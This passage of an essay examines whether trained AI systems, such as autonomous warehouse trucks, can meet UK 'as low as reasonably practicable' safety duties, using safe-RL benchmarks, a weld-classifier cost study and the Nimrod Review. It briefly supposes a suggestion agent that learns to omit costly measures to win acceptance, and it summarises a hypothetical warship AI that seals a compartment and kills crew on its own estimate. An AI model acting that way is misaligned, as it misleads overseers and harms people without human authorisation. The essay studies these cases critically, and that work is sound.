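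They then measured how often this happens. They took policies trained by five standard methods on three simulated tasks in which a robot has to reach goals among hazards, with a budget of 25. The tests covered nine of the fifteen possible combinations of method and task, and each policy ran for 100 episodes with a new layout each time. They calculated the average cost of all the episodes and of the ten worst. In all nine combinations, the average for the ten worst episodes exceeded the budget by 4.4 to 18.2 times.

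Eight of the nine also failed on the ordinary average, so they are evidence of weak training more than of a misleading average. The ninth, Constrained Policy Optimization on the easiest task, is better evidence of a misleading average. Its average cost was 19, but its ten worst episodes averaged 139. It also earned very little reward, 2.9 compared with about 25 for the best methods, so poor performance had not made it safe.

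Tetteh and Fleming tried four stricter kinds of constraint on the same sort of hazard task. With all four, the reward fell towards zero while the worst episodes stayed far above the budget. But in simulated running tasks, several methods kept the worst episodes within budget without losing the reward. Tetteh and Fleming suggest that the difference depends on whether the robot can often do the job and stay safe in the same episode. A warehouse where people and trucks share the aisles looks more like the hazard tasks, which is another reason to change the aisles instead of tightening the constraint on the policy.

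An average can also hide who bears the risk. Under the cap of 0.005, the trucks run fast on one shift in six. If the same crew always works that shift, its members face two and a half times the hourly risk of everyone else, while the expected total for the site stays at 0.005. Unlike the cap, HSE's figures for individual risk would show this difference.

### New patients

The average also covers only the conditions in the training simulator. Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026), in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, tested what happens when those conditions change. They built a simulator of people with diabetes in which an agent recommends insulin doses and meals, and used it to train policies with eight constrained methods. The experiments covered three clinical settings (type 1 diabetes, and type 2 with and without an insulin pump) and three age groups.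 For each combination, they trained the policy on one simulated patient in one-day episodes, then tested it on new patients for seven simulated days.

Kwon and colleagues judged the results by two clinical measures, not by the cost signal used in training, though they checked that the signal rose and fell with clinical risk. The Risk Index increases as blood glucose moves into dangerous territory, especially when it is too low. Time in range is the share of time that glucose spends within healthy limits. The safety requirements they give as examples are a Risk Index below 5 and a time in range above 80%. Seven of the eight methods met both on the training patient, and all seven failed both on the new ones:

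| Measure | Requirement | Training patient, seven methods | New patients, same methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Index | Below 5 | 3.27 to 4.80 | 5.72 to 6.60 |
| Time in range | Above 80% | 82.8% to 89.4% | 74.1% to 77.7% |

The eighth method did badly on everyone, with a Risk Index of about 20.

The experiment used only simulated patients, and it changed both the patients and the length of the episodes, so the figures don't separate the two effects. Training on one patient also makes a large gap more likely, and a policy trained on hundreds might have coped better. Kwon and colleagues chose one because data on individual patients is scarce in practice. The warehouse supplier is in a similar position if it trained the policy on one simulated building and sold it to employers with narrower aisles, or with pickers who wear wet jackets.

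Kwon and colleagues also tried adding a filter after training that predicts how each recommended dose would change the patient's glucose over the next few hours and steers the policy away from doses that look dangerous. For type 1 diabetes, it cut the Risk Index of one common method, PPO-Lag, from 5.75 to 3.96, back under the requirement, without retraining. But for type 2 patients without a pump, it made glucose levels less steady under three of the methods. It also could not fix the eighth method, because it only adjusts recommendations the policy already favours.

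## The claim that a trained system can itself be ALARP

A supplier could correct many of these faults. It could train the truck policy on hundreds of simulated warehouses, test the worst shifts as well as the average one, and add a filter that blocks dangerous moves. It might then tell its customers that the policy is ALARP, and an employer might repeat this to an inspector. The reasoning would go roughly like this:

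1. ALARP names a level of risk.
2. A number can express that level.
3. Engineers can write the number into the system's objective.
4. A system trained to respect the number has that level of risk.
5. Therefore the organization running the system has met its duty.

### Whether ALARP is a level of risk

The best support for the first step comes from the regulator, HSE, which tells its new staff that ALARP "describes the level to which we expect to see workplace risks controlled". After a duty holder has taken every reasonably practicable measure, some amount of risk remains.

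The size of a risk alone doesn't show whether the duty holder has taken all reasonably practicable measures to reduce it. Suppose two warehouses each have an expected 0.004 deaths a year. In the first, the employer could fit barriers cheaply but hasn't. In the second, the aisles are too narrow for barriers, and the employer has already done everything else that is reasonable. The risks are equal, but only the second is ALARP.

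Some Australian engineers think the term ALARP itself encourages this mistake. Richard Robinson and Gaye Francis run R2A, a consultancy that advises companies on safety law. Nadine Cranenburgh's reference page for Engineers Australia, based mainly on their textbook, describes ALARP and SFAIRP as different methods. Under ALARP, an organization sets target criteria for risk and reduces each risk only until it meets them. Under SFAIRP, it tests every practicable precaution for reasonableness, whatever the level of risk. Cranenburgh adds that the targets are subjective and generally differ between organizations.

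In their podcast episode *Target Levels of Risk & Safety*, Robinson and Francis describe an electricity company with a substation beside a railway. In a fault, the steel rails could have carried dangerous voltages a long way, although this was unlikely. The company looked for a way to remove the hazard, and the cheapest was to sell the site and buy another down the road. Francis thinks that with a target level of risk, the company would instead have asked whether the risk was bad enough to need any action.

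R2A's *Consultation on the model Work Health and Safety Regulations* (2022) makes the same point about land near hazardous sites. Planners often draw a line on a map where the calculated risk falls to one in a million a year. R2A argues that Australian law concerns how effective the controls are, not the degree of hazard. A person could live safely next to a chemical plant in a concrete bunker with its own oxygen supply, though R2A admits the bunker would be ugly and "hugely expensive".

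HSE holds that the two terms call for the same tests, and so does the Australian rail regulator, ONRSR, in *Meaning of duty to ensure safety so far as is reasonably practicable* (2021). But ONRSR agrees with Robinson and Francis about targets. It expects railways to reduce a risk as far as is reasonably practicable even if they have classed it as broadly acceptable, and it says the test "can never be a simple formula". It still encourages them to set an upper limit, provided that the limit doesn't weaken the duty. Robinson and Francis undervalue numbers here, because an upper limit can rule out an activity before anyone discusses what safety costs.

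In Britain, ORR agrees with HSE about the tests but prefers the statute's wording, so it changed ALARP to SFAIRP when it revised guidance it had inherited. In Rail Technology Magazine's *Risk management for railway engineering* (2017), ORR's risk specialist Ben Shirley explained that SFAIRP is "what duty holders will be judged on" in a prosecution.

Robinson now says that ALARP is "mutating into SFAIRP", and he and Francis have decided to criticize target levels of risk instead. The remaining dispute is mostly about a label, and the argument that a trained system can itself be ALARP fails whichever side is right. If ALARP means a target level of risk, reaching it doesn't meet the statutory duty, and if ALARP means the same tests as the statute, it isn't a target level that a system can reach.

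### Whether a number can express it

HSE publishes numeric limits, and cost-benefit analysis can put a figure on a particular measure. The most developed version of this idea comes from radiation protection, which has a similar standard called ALARA, "as low as reasonably achievable". IAEA (2021), the international nuclear agency, teaches it using a system that EDF, the French nuclear operator, set up in 2003. EDF puts a price on each unit of radiation dose that its workers receive, and the price rises with the dose they already get in a year:

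| Worker's yearly dose (millisieverts) | Price per unit of dose avoided |
|---|---|
| 0 to 10 | €650 |
| 10 to 16 | €1,300 |
| 16 to 20 | €1,800 |

In the IAEA's exercise, a group of scaffolders expects to receive 20 units between them on a job. Measure A would reduce this to 18 for €500, and measure B to 16 for €4,000. Both together would reduce it to 14. The trainee has to find the cheapest combination once the dose is priced, first for scaffolders who average 8 millisieverts a year and then for scaffolders who average 12. The sums come out like this:

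| Choice | Units of dose | Cost of measures | Total at €650 a unit | Total at €1,300 a unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 20 | €0 | €13,000 | €26,000 |
| A | 18 | €500 | €12,200 | €23,900 |
| B | 16 | €4,000 | €14,400 | €24,800 |
| Both | 14 | €4,500 | €13,600 | €22,700 |

Scaffolders who average 8 millisieverts should get measure A, and those who average 12 should get both measures. An engineer could write this schedule into an agent's objective as a penalty that gets steeper for people who have already been exposed. Such a penalty would fit Lord Justice Tucker's view that cost counts for less as the risk grows better than a flat cap would.

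But EDF's figures are prices. The dose level they lead to is 18 units for one group and 14 for the other, and it would change again if someone thought of a measure C. Someone at EDF also had to choose the prices.

Utility theory extends the method to things that are hard to price. In multi-attribute utility theory, decision-makers score each option on several attributes, such as risk, money and public concern, weight each attribute, and add up the weighted scores. *A comparison of CBA and MAUT for ALARP decision-making* (French, Atherton and Bedford, 1999) compares this approach with cost-benefit analysis for ALARP decisions.

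The weights imply a disproportion factor. Suppose the warehouse managers score risk from 0 (0.010 expected deaths a year) to 1 (none), and money from 0 (£200,000 lost) to 1 (nothing lost). If they weight the two equally, avoiding 0.010 expected deaths is worth £200,000 to them, or £20m per death. That is a factor of 10 if the value of preventing a fatality is £2m. If they give money three times the weight of risk, the factor drops to 3.3. Utility theory makes such choices explicit and keeps them consistent from one decision to the next, but it can't determine which weights a court would accept.

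Even a well-chosen number may be impossible to check. The engineer Miller complains that because major accidents are so rare, British courts have said little about high-hazard industries, which has let unscientific methods of prediction develop almost unchallenged. Deaths are also rare in the truck example. To be 95% confident from experience alone that expected deaths were below the supplier's cap of 0.005 a year, the employer would have to run the warehouse for about 600 years without a death. Close approaches happen often enough to count, but estimating deaths from them requires a model that somebody has to justify.

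### Whether training gives the system that level

Writing a number into an objective is the easiest step to defend, because engineers do it routinely. Optimization may also have a place in ALARP decisions. Staff at California's utilities regulator suggested that it would benefit customers by keeping rates no higher than necessary for the level of safety the utility and the regulator wanted (CPUC, 2015). They also said that ALARP is more than cost-benefit analysis. They were asking how much a company should spend on reducing risk, so the optimizer would compare the company's possible safety measures, whereas training a truck policy compares only ways of driving.

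The inference from a number in the objective to the level of risk in the aisles is much weaker. As the last section showed, a cost signal can miss a hazard, and a policy that stays within budget in simulation can go well over it in new conditions. A defender could argue, with some justification, that these are problems of evidence that enough testing would solve. Safety engineers have a method for setting out what that evidence would have to show.

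Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), at the consultancy Adelard, wrote safety case templates for autonomous systems that contain machine learning. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. They wrote the templates for Britain's defence laboratory and assumed that British regulations would apply. Each template starts with a claim and splits it into smaller claims until evidence can support or refute each one.

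One of their patterns, which fits the trained system closely, replaces the claim that a system has some property with the claim that it meets a set of requirements. This is allowed only if someone also justifies the claim that the requirements are well defined, complete and valid. In the warehouse, the supplier replaces "the trucks are safe enough" with "the policy stays within its budget". Training and testing give evidence that the policy stays within its budget, but not that the budget is the right requirement or that the cost signal includes every way a truck can hurt somebody.

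Bloomfield and colleagues also ask whoever writes the case to look for "defeaters", or reasons to doubt it. Their examples include unaddressed hazards, tests with too little coverage, and personal bias. The writer must either answer each doubt or accept less confidence in the claim.

The templates cover far more than the learned component. Separate templates address a learned sensor, a monitor that can trigger recovery actions, and changes to the system after it enters service. The hazard analysis template includes a claim that the analysis has identified all potential controls. Testing the policy cannot support this claim, because the controls for the trucks would include barriers, one-way aisles and human drivers.

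### A classifier for welds

*Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* (Di Francesco, Forest and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough attempt to calculate whether a real trained model is ALARP. Three of the five authors list an affiliation with HSE at its Buxton site, where its science division is based, but the paper is research, not HSE policy.

Their example is a neural network that uses X-ray images (radiographs) to classify welds as sound, cracked, porous (with gas bubbles trapped in the metal), or lacking penetration (the weld metal does not reach the full depth of the joint). An inspector may need minutes to review an image carefully, while a network takes almost no time. Earlier research had shown that networks can do the task, so Di Francesco and colleagues asked when a company should use one.

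They define model risk as the expected harm from wrong or misused outputs. For a weld in a given true state, they calculate it by adding up, over everything the model might output:

> chance of that output × cost of the decision it leads to

A model that nobody acts on therefore carries no risk beyond the cost of developing it. Di Francesco and colleagues tested the network on 246 images it had not been trained on:

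| True state | Images | Classified correctly | Wrongly passed as sound | Other errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 77 | 72 | | 5 |
| Cracked | 64 | 62 | 2 | 0 |
| Porous | 45 | 37 | 7 | 1 |
| Lacking penetration | 60 | 60 | 0 | 0 |

They treated these rates as uncertain. Their statistical method is equivalent to adding one imaginary image for each possible result in each row. The network found all 60 welds that lacked penetration, but its estimated chance of missing the next one is still 1 in 64.

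They assumed that it costs £350 for an inspector to evaluate one radiograph, and £1,000 to repair a crack, £500 for porosity and £3,000 for lack of penetration. If a weld lacking penetration goes unrepaired and fails, there is about a three in four chance that the failure is minor, such as a leak, and costs around £50,000. Otherwise it is major, such as a rupture, and costs £240,000 on average. The average across both kinds is £97,500. A failure from a crack costs half as much, and one from porosity a tenth as much.

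They then compared three ways of working. In the manual one, an inspector evaluates every image and never makes a mistake. In the automated one, the company repairs whatever the network flags. In the hybrid, an inspector checks a weld only if the network reports a crack or lack of penetration. The expected cost per radiograph, to the nearest pound, was:

| True state | Manual | Automated | Hybrid |
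|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | £350 | £93 | £44 |
| Cracked | £1,350 | £3,156 | £3,441 |
| Porous | £850 | £2,424 | £2,283 |
| Lacking penetration | £3,350 | £4,502 | £4,825 |

The hybrid is cheapest for sound welds, and the inspector is cheapest for every kind of defect, so the best choice for a project depends on what share of its welds are sound. If the only defects are porosity, the hybrid is cheapest when more than 82.4% of welds are sound. The threshold is 87.2% if they are all cracks, and about 84.5% with equal numbers of the three defects.

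The network made no mistakes in testing on welds lacking penetration, yet automation costs £1,152 more than the inspector. The extra cost comes entirely from possible errors that testing on sixty images can't rule out. If the network truly never missed such a weld, automation would save the £350 inspection fee.

Di Francesco and colleagues use this uncertainty to decide how much more testing is worthwhile. They compare the expected cost of the best choice on current evidence with the expected cost if the company could first learn exactly how reliable the network was. The difference is the most that further testing could be worth. For 100 radiographs of welds lacking penetration, this limit is £5,107, and real tests would be worth less because they never remove all the uncertainty. For sound welds, more testing would be worth nothing, because no plausible result would change the choice of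 the hybrid.

They propose that model risk has reached ALARP at the point where further testing would cost more than its benefits in reducing risk.

### What the calculation leaves out

That stopping point is weaker than the legal test of gross disproportion. Di Francesco and colleagues define ALARP without the word "gross" and choose between strategies by lowest total cost, which amounts to a disproportion factor of 1.

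The difference is large enough to reverse their result. For 1,000 welds, 100 of them cracked, the hybrid costs about £384,000 in total and manual inspection £450,000, so the hybrid is cheaper. But the hybrid's total includes about £215,000 of expected failures, because the network would miss four or five of the cracks. As a safety measure, manual inspection costs about £282,000 more than the hybrid, excluding failures, and avoids £215,000 of harm. The ratio of cost to harm avoided is 1.3, far below any usual disproportion factor, so the company would have to keep the inspector.

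The same figures show how many welds would have to be sound before the company could refuse manual inspection, if all the defects were cracks:

| Disproportion factor | Share of welds that must be sound |
|---|---|
| 1 (lowest total cost) | 87.2% |
| 3 | 95.4% |
| 10 | 98.6% |

These calculations treat the whole cost of a failure as harm to people, and the published figures don't separate deaths and injuries from damaged equipment. If only a tenth of the cost were harm to people and the company would have paid for the rest itself, the ratio for the 1,000 welds would be about 4. The company could then refuse manual inspection at a factor of 3 but not at 10, so an ALARP decision would need that breakdown.

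The assumption that the human inspector is perfect, by contrast, makes the network look worse. Di Francesco and colleagues admit that this is unrealistic, and chose it to make the comparison as hard as possible for the network. Real inspectors get tired, and on these costs full automation would be as cheap as an inspector who missed about one crack in 26, even if every weld were cracked. Allowing for human error would help the hybrid much less, since most cracks would still go to the same inspector. Di Francesco and colleagues say their method can use real error rates, which a company would have to measure.

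A more basic problem is that the calculation only finds the cheapest of three strategies. The hybrid sends an inspector the welds that the network flags, which saves money on unnecessary repairs, but the dangerous errors are among the welds that the network passes, and nobody inspects those. An obvious fourth option is to inspect any weld to which the network assigns even a small probability of a crack. With a £350 inspection and a £48,750 failure, this would pay for itself whenever the chance of a crack was above about 0.7%, provided that the network's probabilities were reliable. The company could also inspect a random sample of the welds that the network passes, use another kind of test, or train its welders better. The legal test would cover all of these options.

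The £5,107 also measures an expected saving in inspection fees rather than an improvement in safety. For welds lacking penetration, the best choice on current evidence is the perfect inspector, who never misses one. Further testing could change that choice only by showing that the network is good enough to replace the inspector, and replacing the inspector would raise the chance of a missed defect slightly from zero. A company can sensibly ask how much to pay to find out whether it can do without an inspector, but the answer doesn't show that a risk is as low as reasonably practicable.

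Despite these faults, the study is a much better model for an ALARP decision than a number in an objective. Di Francesco and colleagues trained the network to recognise defects and brought in the costs only afterwards, when comparing ways of using it, so the organization does the optimizing. They want duty holders to document how the model's outputs become decisions and what could follow, set out who is responsible for what, and compile the evidence that further risk reduction would be disproportionate. Independent safety auditors would then check this. They also want the safety case reviewed when monitoring, retraining or a change in operations undermines its assumptions.

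They take part of this approach from banking, where regulators now hold boards accountable for the models a bank uses. They quote an official review of the 2008 financial crisis, which found that mathematical sophistication had provided "false assurance".

### What "this model is ALARP" can mean

System safety assurance, an established engineering discipline, has led to a similar mistake. Procter (2019), writing for the Australian rail industry, found that people often apply its methods as if doing so fulfilled all their SFAIRP duties. He says the methods and the duties overlap considerably but don't align precisely, particularly when an organization has to demonstrate diligence in its decisions.

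"This model is ALARP" can be reasonable shorthand for a longer statement about a duty holder's decision. For the weld classifier, the full statement might be that a named company uses this version of the network on this project's welds, expects at least 99% of them to be sound, and has compared the hybrid with full manual inspection and every other measure it could identify. On a stated date, it concluded that the cost of each further measure was grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Somebody can check every part of that statement, and the company would have to prove it in court if the prosecution showed that people had been at risk. The statement could stop being true without any change to the network, for instance if the company hired less experienced welders and more welds had cracks.

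A supplier can also use the phrase about its own duty under section 6 of the Act. The truck supplier could claim to have met that duty if it had considered better sensors, more varied simulations, a lower budget and a lower top speed, and had recorded why it rejected each one it didn't adopt. That claim would be about the supplier's own design decisions, and the warehouse employer would still have to decide about the barriers.

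## Which steps can be delegated to training, and which stay with people

The warehouse employer can't hand over its ALARP decision whole, but it can hand over parts of the work. The decision has eight steps:

1. Find the hazards.
2. List the measures that could reduce them.
3. Estimate the risk, with and without each measure.
4. Put a value on the harm and set the disproportion factor.
5. Choose actions from moment to moment while the system runs.
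6. Notice when something has changed.
7. Restrict the system or withdraw it.
8. Accept the residual risk and defend the record of the decision.

### Four questions for each step

Four questions help to decide which steps the employer can delegate:

- Is the choice inside the agent's action set, where training can improve it?
- Did someone who answers for the choice set the values behind it? That means a person or organization that an inspector can question and a court can convict.
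- Can somebody check the result independently, without relying on the agent's own sensors or the supplier's word?
- Can the organization revise the choice when knowledge changes?

For the warehouse, the answers are:

| Step | In the action set? | Values set by someone who answers for them? | Independent check? | Revisable? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find hazards | No | Yes, if the employer decides what counts as harm | Partly, since nobody can prove that the list is complete | Yes | Software can assist |
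| List measures | No | Yes, if the employer decides what is worth considering | Yes, against good practice and the pickers' ideas | Yes | Software can assist |
| Estimate risk | No | Yes, if the employer approves the assumptions | Yes, but slowly for rare accidents | Yes | Software can assist |
| Value harm, set the factor | No, training takes these numbers as given | Only if someone with authority chooses them | Yes, if the employer writes down its reasons | Yes, followed by retraining | Must stay with people |
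| Choose actions | Yes | Yes, if the employer has approved the reward, cost signal and limits | Yes, with site tests and separate sensors | Yes, by retraining or tighter limits | Can be built into training |
| Notice change | Partly, because the truck knows only what it senses | Yes, if people set the alarm levels | Yes, with separate sensors and incident reports | Yes | Software can assist |
| Restrict or withdraw | Partly, because a truck can stop itself but can't retire the fleet | Yes, if people set the triggers | Yes, by testing the stop | Yes | Stopping can be built in, but withdrawal and restarting must stay with people |
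| Accept and defend | No | Only if the duty holder does it | Yes, by an inspector or a court | Yes, by the duty holder | Must stay with people |

Someone has to find the hazards before engineers can put them into the cost signal. Chambers (2025), in *A Risk Assessment Approach for Artificial Intelligence (AI) based Systems*, adapts HAZOP, an established method in which a team goes through a system part by part and uses guide words to imagine what could go wrong. Chambers works in HSE's science division, though his slides don't represent HSE policy. He adds guide words for AI, such as "misinterpretation", "overconfidence" and "drift", and applies them to a small self-driving vehicle that carries parts around a factory. The hazards he finds include a shiny floor that the vehicle mistakes for open space, and dark objects that it detects badly because the training data contained too few of them.

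Software could work through more combinations of guide words and vehicle parts than a team has patience for, but the team has to know the site. McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues point out in *The Safety of Autonomy* (2024) that the same humanoid robot would face different hazards in a factory than in a retirement home.

Estimating risk also involves judgment. Chambers scores four ways the vehicle could fail by multiplying ratings for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection. Misreading the surroundings, and so failing to see a person, scores highest, at 9 × 5 × 7 = 315. Software can do the multiplication and could estimate the frequency from test data, but a person still has to explain to an inspector why the frequency was rated 5.

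The value of harm and the disproportion factor are harder to delegate, because no test result could show that a factor of 3 is correct. Technical standards don't settle them either. The Safety Critical Systems Club (2022), a British professional network, has published assurance objectives for autonomous systems, including one to define acceptably safe behavior for the vehicle or other platform. By design, the document hardly mentions legal requirements and omits organizational matters such as staff competence. A developer could meet that objective without anyone deciding who is accountable for the definition.

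### Choices made near people

At a blind corner, there may be half a second to decide whether to slow a truck down. No supervisor could approve that decision in time, and employers have always left such decisions to drivers. McDermid and colleagues note that when a system leaves the conditions its designers planned for, handing control back to a person can be impracticable or even unethical. For example, a supervisor who is given control of a truck two metres from a picker can do very little to prevent a collision.

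The employer can still choose the values in advance. Suppose slowing down takes three seconds and a truck's time is worth £30 an hour, so each slowdown costs 2.5p. If slowing down lowers the chance of killing someone by one in a billion, the benefit is worth 0.2p at £2m per death, and the cost is 12.5 times the benefit. A policy trained to slow down unless the cost is more than 10 times the benefit wouldn't slow down. If the truck detected something unclear ahead, and slowing down would lower the chance by one in 100 million, the cost would be 1.25 times the benefit and the policy would slow down. The policy could make this comparison more consistently than a tired driver.

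Over a year, the trucks might pass that corner a million times. Not slowing down would save the employer £25,000 and cause 0.001 expected deaths, valued at £2,000. A warning light that prevented the same deaths for £1,000 a year would cost half the value of its benefit, so the employer would have to install it. The policy only decides whether to slow down on each pass and can't install a light, so the employer has to examine the corner before relying on the policy to handle it.

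A trained network is also hard to check independently. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, argue that testing alone can't justify very high confidence in a system. Engineers normally get the remaining confidence from understanding how the system works inside, which they can't yet do for a trained network. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend surrounding the network with simpler components that monitor it and intervene, but they concede that these components often need machine learning too, to perceive their surroundings. A warehouse truck can partly avoid this problem, because a laser scanner can trigger a stop for anything in the truck's path without recognizing it as a person.

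Chambers shows how several safeguards combine. In one of his scenarios, conditions have changed since training, and without safeguards the vehicle would have a collision about once in ten years. The target is one in 100,000 years. He assumes four safeguards:

| Safeguard | Chance that it fails when needed |
|---|---|
| Software that detects unusual behavior and puts the vehicle in a safe state | 1 in 10 |
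| A remote operator who takes over | 1 in 10 |
| A separate laser-based system for avoiding collisions | 1 in 100 |
| A hard-wired emergency stop button that an operator presses | 1 in 10 |

If the safeguards fail independently, the chance of a collision is one in a million per year, a tenth of the target. Chambers warns that the detection software may fail together with the driving software if both learned from similar data, and that the operator may be tired or slow. He treats the stop button as independent because its wiring doesn't depend on the AI. But if the operator who should have taken over is also the one who should press the button, an inattentive operator defeats both safeguards. Counting the two as one raises the chance to one in 100,000, which is the target. If the detection software also misses whatever the driving software missed, the chance is one in 10,000, ten times the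 target.

Some choices that affect people nearby should be kept out of an agent's action set. *Autonomy is the answer, what was the question again?*, by Spayne, Lacey and colleagues, describes a hypothetical AI system that manages a warship's machinery. A fire starts in a compartment where engineers are working. The system estimates that they can neither put it out nor escape before the fire reaches a leaking fuel valve, so it seals the compartment and removes the oxygen. The engineers die and the ship survives. A human chief engineer might or might not have done the same.

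Sealing the compartment kills particular people, and the only evidence that they couldn't escape is an estimate by the system that sealed it. The truck that slows down less often at the corner adds a tiny risk for everyone in the aisle, which the employer can weigh beforehand. An organization that foresees such a fire should decide in advance who may give the order to seal the compartment, and give that person the control. If a fire could spread too fast for that person to act, a senior person should approve and sign the exact rule for automatic release. An escape hatch might remove the dilemma and cost much less than the AI system.

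### An agent that proposes its own measures

Instead of an agent that only drives a truck, suppose the employer buys a more capable one that reads near-miss logs, floor plans and safety bulletins and sends suggestions to the site manager. Spayne and colleagues think a suitably instructed language model could assess the risks of a vast combination of scenarios. Such an agent might recommend barriers in its first week. Because proposing measures would be one of its available actions, the objection that training can't find the barriers would no longer apply to it.

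The agent would also make the employer's position more demanding, because its reports would put the employer on notice of hazards, just as the supplier's warning about wet jackets did. Under *Baker*, better-informed firms became liable sooner, so an employer might prefer not to buy the agent, or might restrict what it reports. A prosecutor could reply that keeping the agent's warnings switched on was itself reasonably practicable.

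It would be hard to notice what the agent leaves out. If its developers trained it on how often managers accept its suggestions, it would probably learn to suggest cheap measures and might never suggest running fewer trucks. The employer could ask pickers and supervisors to write their own list before they see the agent's. It could also plant known hazards in the records and count how many the agent finds.

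The employer might go further and let the agent order the barriers. Companies give safety managers spending limits, and nothing in the 1974 Act prevents an employer from giving software one. The legal test is about refusing measures, so letting the agent adopt a measure is less risky for the employer than letting it reject one. The agent could be allowed to slow the trucks, close an aisle or buy a mirror, but only a person could refuse a measure because of its cost.

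The agent's freedom to adopt safety measures also needs limits, because a barrier can block a fire exit and a closed aisle can crowd the next one. An agent with no penalty for stopping the trucks may also stop them so often that managers disconnect it. These risks are reasons to review its interventions regularly, but failing to intervene when needed is the worse error. So any truck, picker or monitoring agent should be able to stop the fleet, while only a named person should be able to restart it.

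### What the law forbids and what is unwise

The Act doesn't list tasks that only a human may perform, but an employer can't delegate its duty or its liability, and the burden of proof under section 40 stays with it. Regulations under the Act also require employers to appoint competent people to help them comply, and to consult their employees about health and safety. Software can prepare material for both, but it can't be the competent person or give the employees' opinion.

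Most other delegation is lawful in itself. An employer would commit no offence just by letting the supplier's software choose the disproportion factor, but it would be unwise, because "the software recommended it" would not justify a factor of 3 to a jury. Letting one model both drive the trucks and estimate how dangerous they are would also be unwise, because its errors could affect the driving and the estimate in the same way.

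The general duty can make an unwise delegation unlawful. If having a person check the aisles before each restart would prevent accidents at modest cost, an employer that leaves out the check fails to take a reasonably practicable measure. The duty can also require automation. A laser scanner reacts faster than a supervisor, so an employer that relied on a supervisor to stop the trucks when a scanner was affordable could be in breach.

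### A safety case that became paperwork

Reserving steps for people is worthwhile only if people carry them out, and organizations with far more time and money than a warehouse have sometimes failed badly at this. On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all fourteen people on board died. Fuel had most likely overflowed during refuelling and touched a very hot pipe. Charles Haddon-Cave, a lawyer, investigated the loss for the government and published *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

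The Nimrod had a safety case, which was meant to find such dangers. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, carried out the first two phases, and the Ministry of Defence's Nimrod project team carried out the third. QinetiQ, another defence company, was the independent adviser. The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage of the Review quoted in *Normalisation of Deviance* in the London Review of Books.

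According to the Review's executive summary, in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", and deliberately didn't tell its customer how many it had left that way. Those hazards included the hot pipe. The project team didn't read the reports carefully, and QinetiQ signed off the work without having read any of them. The project team later rated the fire hazard "Tolerable". Many of those involved assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for thirty years.

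In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) adds that the sign-off took place during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon. Nobody at RAF Kinloss, where the Nimrods were based, had helped write the safety case, and very few there knew it existed. He found similar faults in military safety cases generally. Consultants who might never have seen the equipment wrote long documents, partly to justify their invoices. They gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones, and set out to show that the equipment was safe instead of asking how it might be unsafe.

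Witnesses had already made similar criticisms at the inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash. A railway inspector told Lord Cullen that using outside consultants to write safety cases was "completely ineffective", and another witness said that auditors tended to follow paper trails without checking what was happening on the ground.

People also disagreed about what ALARP means. A coroner recommended grounding the Nimrod fleet until certain repairs were complete, and Haddon-Cave concluded that the recommendation was based on a misunderstanding of the term.

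A very simple program could have prevented anyone from marking the Nimrod safety case as complete while 40% of the hazards were open. That supports using software to help with hazards and records, but not letting it accept the risk. A model trained on thirty years of Nimrod flights would have had no example of this kind of explosion, and might well have rated the aircraft safe, as the people who thought it was safe anyway did. When people accepted the risk, Haddon-Cave could at least identify and criticize those who had signed without reading.

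### The duty holders who came after

Haddon-Cave calls safety cases invaluable when people use them properly, and he wanted to keep them. He recommended that the armed services or their regulator write them instead of industry, with a major role for the people who fly and maintain the aircraft. He also wanted to rename them "Risk Cases", because they are about managing risk. The government accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations but rejected the new name, according to the Military Aviation Authority's *5 years on from Haddon-Cave* (2014). The Authority began work in April 2010, and the new system has clearly defined duty holders and focuses on risk to life.

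In the armed forces, a "duty holder" is a particular officer or official who owns a risk and can authorize it, which is a narrower meaning than in the 1974 Act. Spayne and colleagues explain that in the Royal Navy, a ship's commanding officer manages minor risks, and more serious ones go up a chain to people senior enough to accept them. Equipment authorities argue in safety cases that a machine is "safe to operate", while separate training authorities make sure that its crew can "operate safely". Spayne and colleagues compare this division to the roadworthiness certificate for a car and the licence for its driver.

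They then ask whether the structure suits autonomous systems, and conclude that it suits them poorly. They reviewed assurance methods from several industries and interviewed twenty people from the ministry and industry, most of whom confused automation with autonomy. Training authorities know how to train sailors but can't validate a data set, and equipment authorities can't assess a learned model with their usual software certification. They propose a third category, "safe to operate itself safely", for systems that are both the equipment and its operator. Such a system would start with interim accreditation, could earn full accreditation through consistent safe performance, and could lose it at any time.

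The findings are preliminary. They come from Navy-funded doctoral research, and Spayne and colleagues were still testing the model in interviews. The problem they describe is mostly a lack of expertise. A commanding officer can own the risk of an autonomous weapon, as they do with a conventional one, if someone who understands the training data advises them. A label saying that a machine can safely operate itself could make that officer's responsibility less obvious.

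The plan to build trust through repeated satisfactory performance also needs care, because the Nimrod aircraft performed satisfactorily for thirty years and was still unsafe. Spayne and colleagues partly guard against this by requiring live monitoring and continuing validation of data. They also include a decision point at which the organization asks whether the system needs to be autonomous at all, a question about risk-reduction measures that would not come up in training.

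It is harder to tell whether the new structure has made people think more carefully. The Military Aviation Authority (MAA) External Audit Panel could confirm that the ministry had appointed a three-star officer to head the regulator. The shortcomings of the Nimrod safety case are now described in the MAA's manual on aircraft safety cases, *MASSC Issue 3*, and in an appendix to ONR's guidance for nuclear inspectors, *Safety cases*. None of this shows how many people now read a safety case before signing it. *Safety Cases*, a 2021 article by Habli and colleagues, treats it as an open question which research methods could show that safety cases work at all.

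### Reviewers who miss errors

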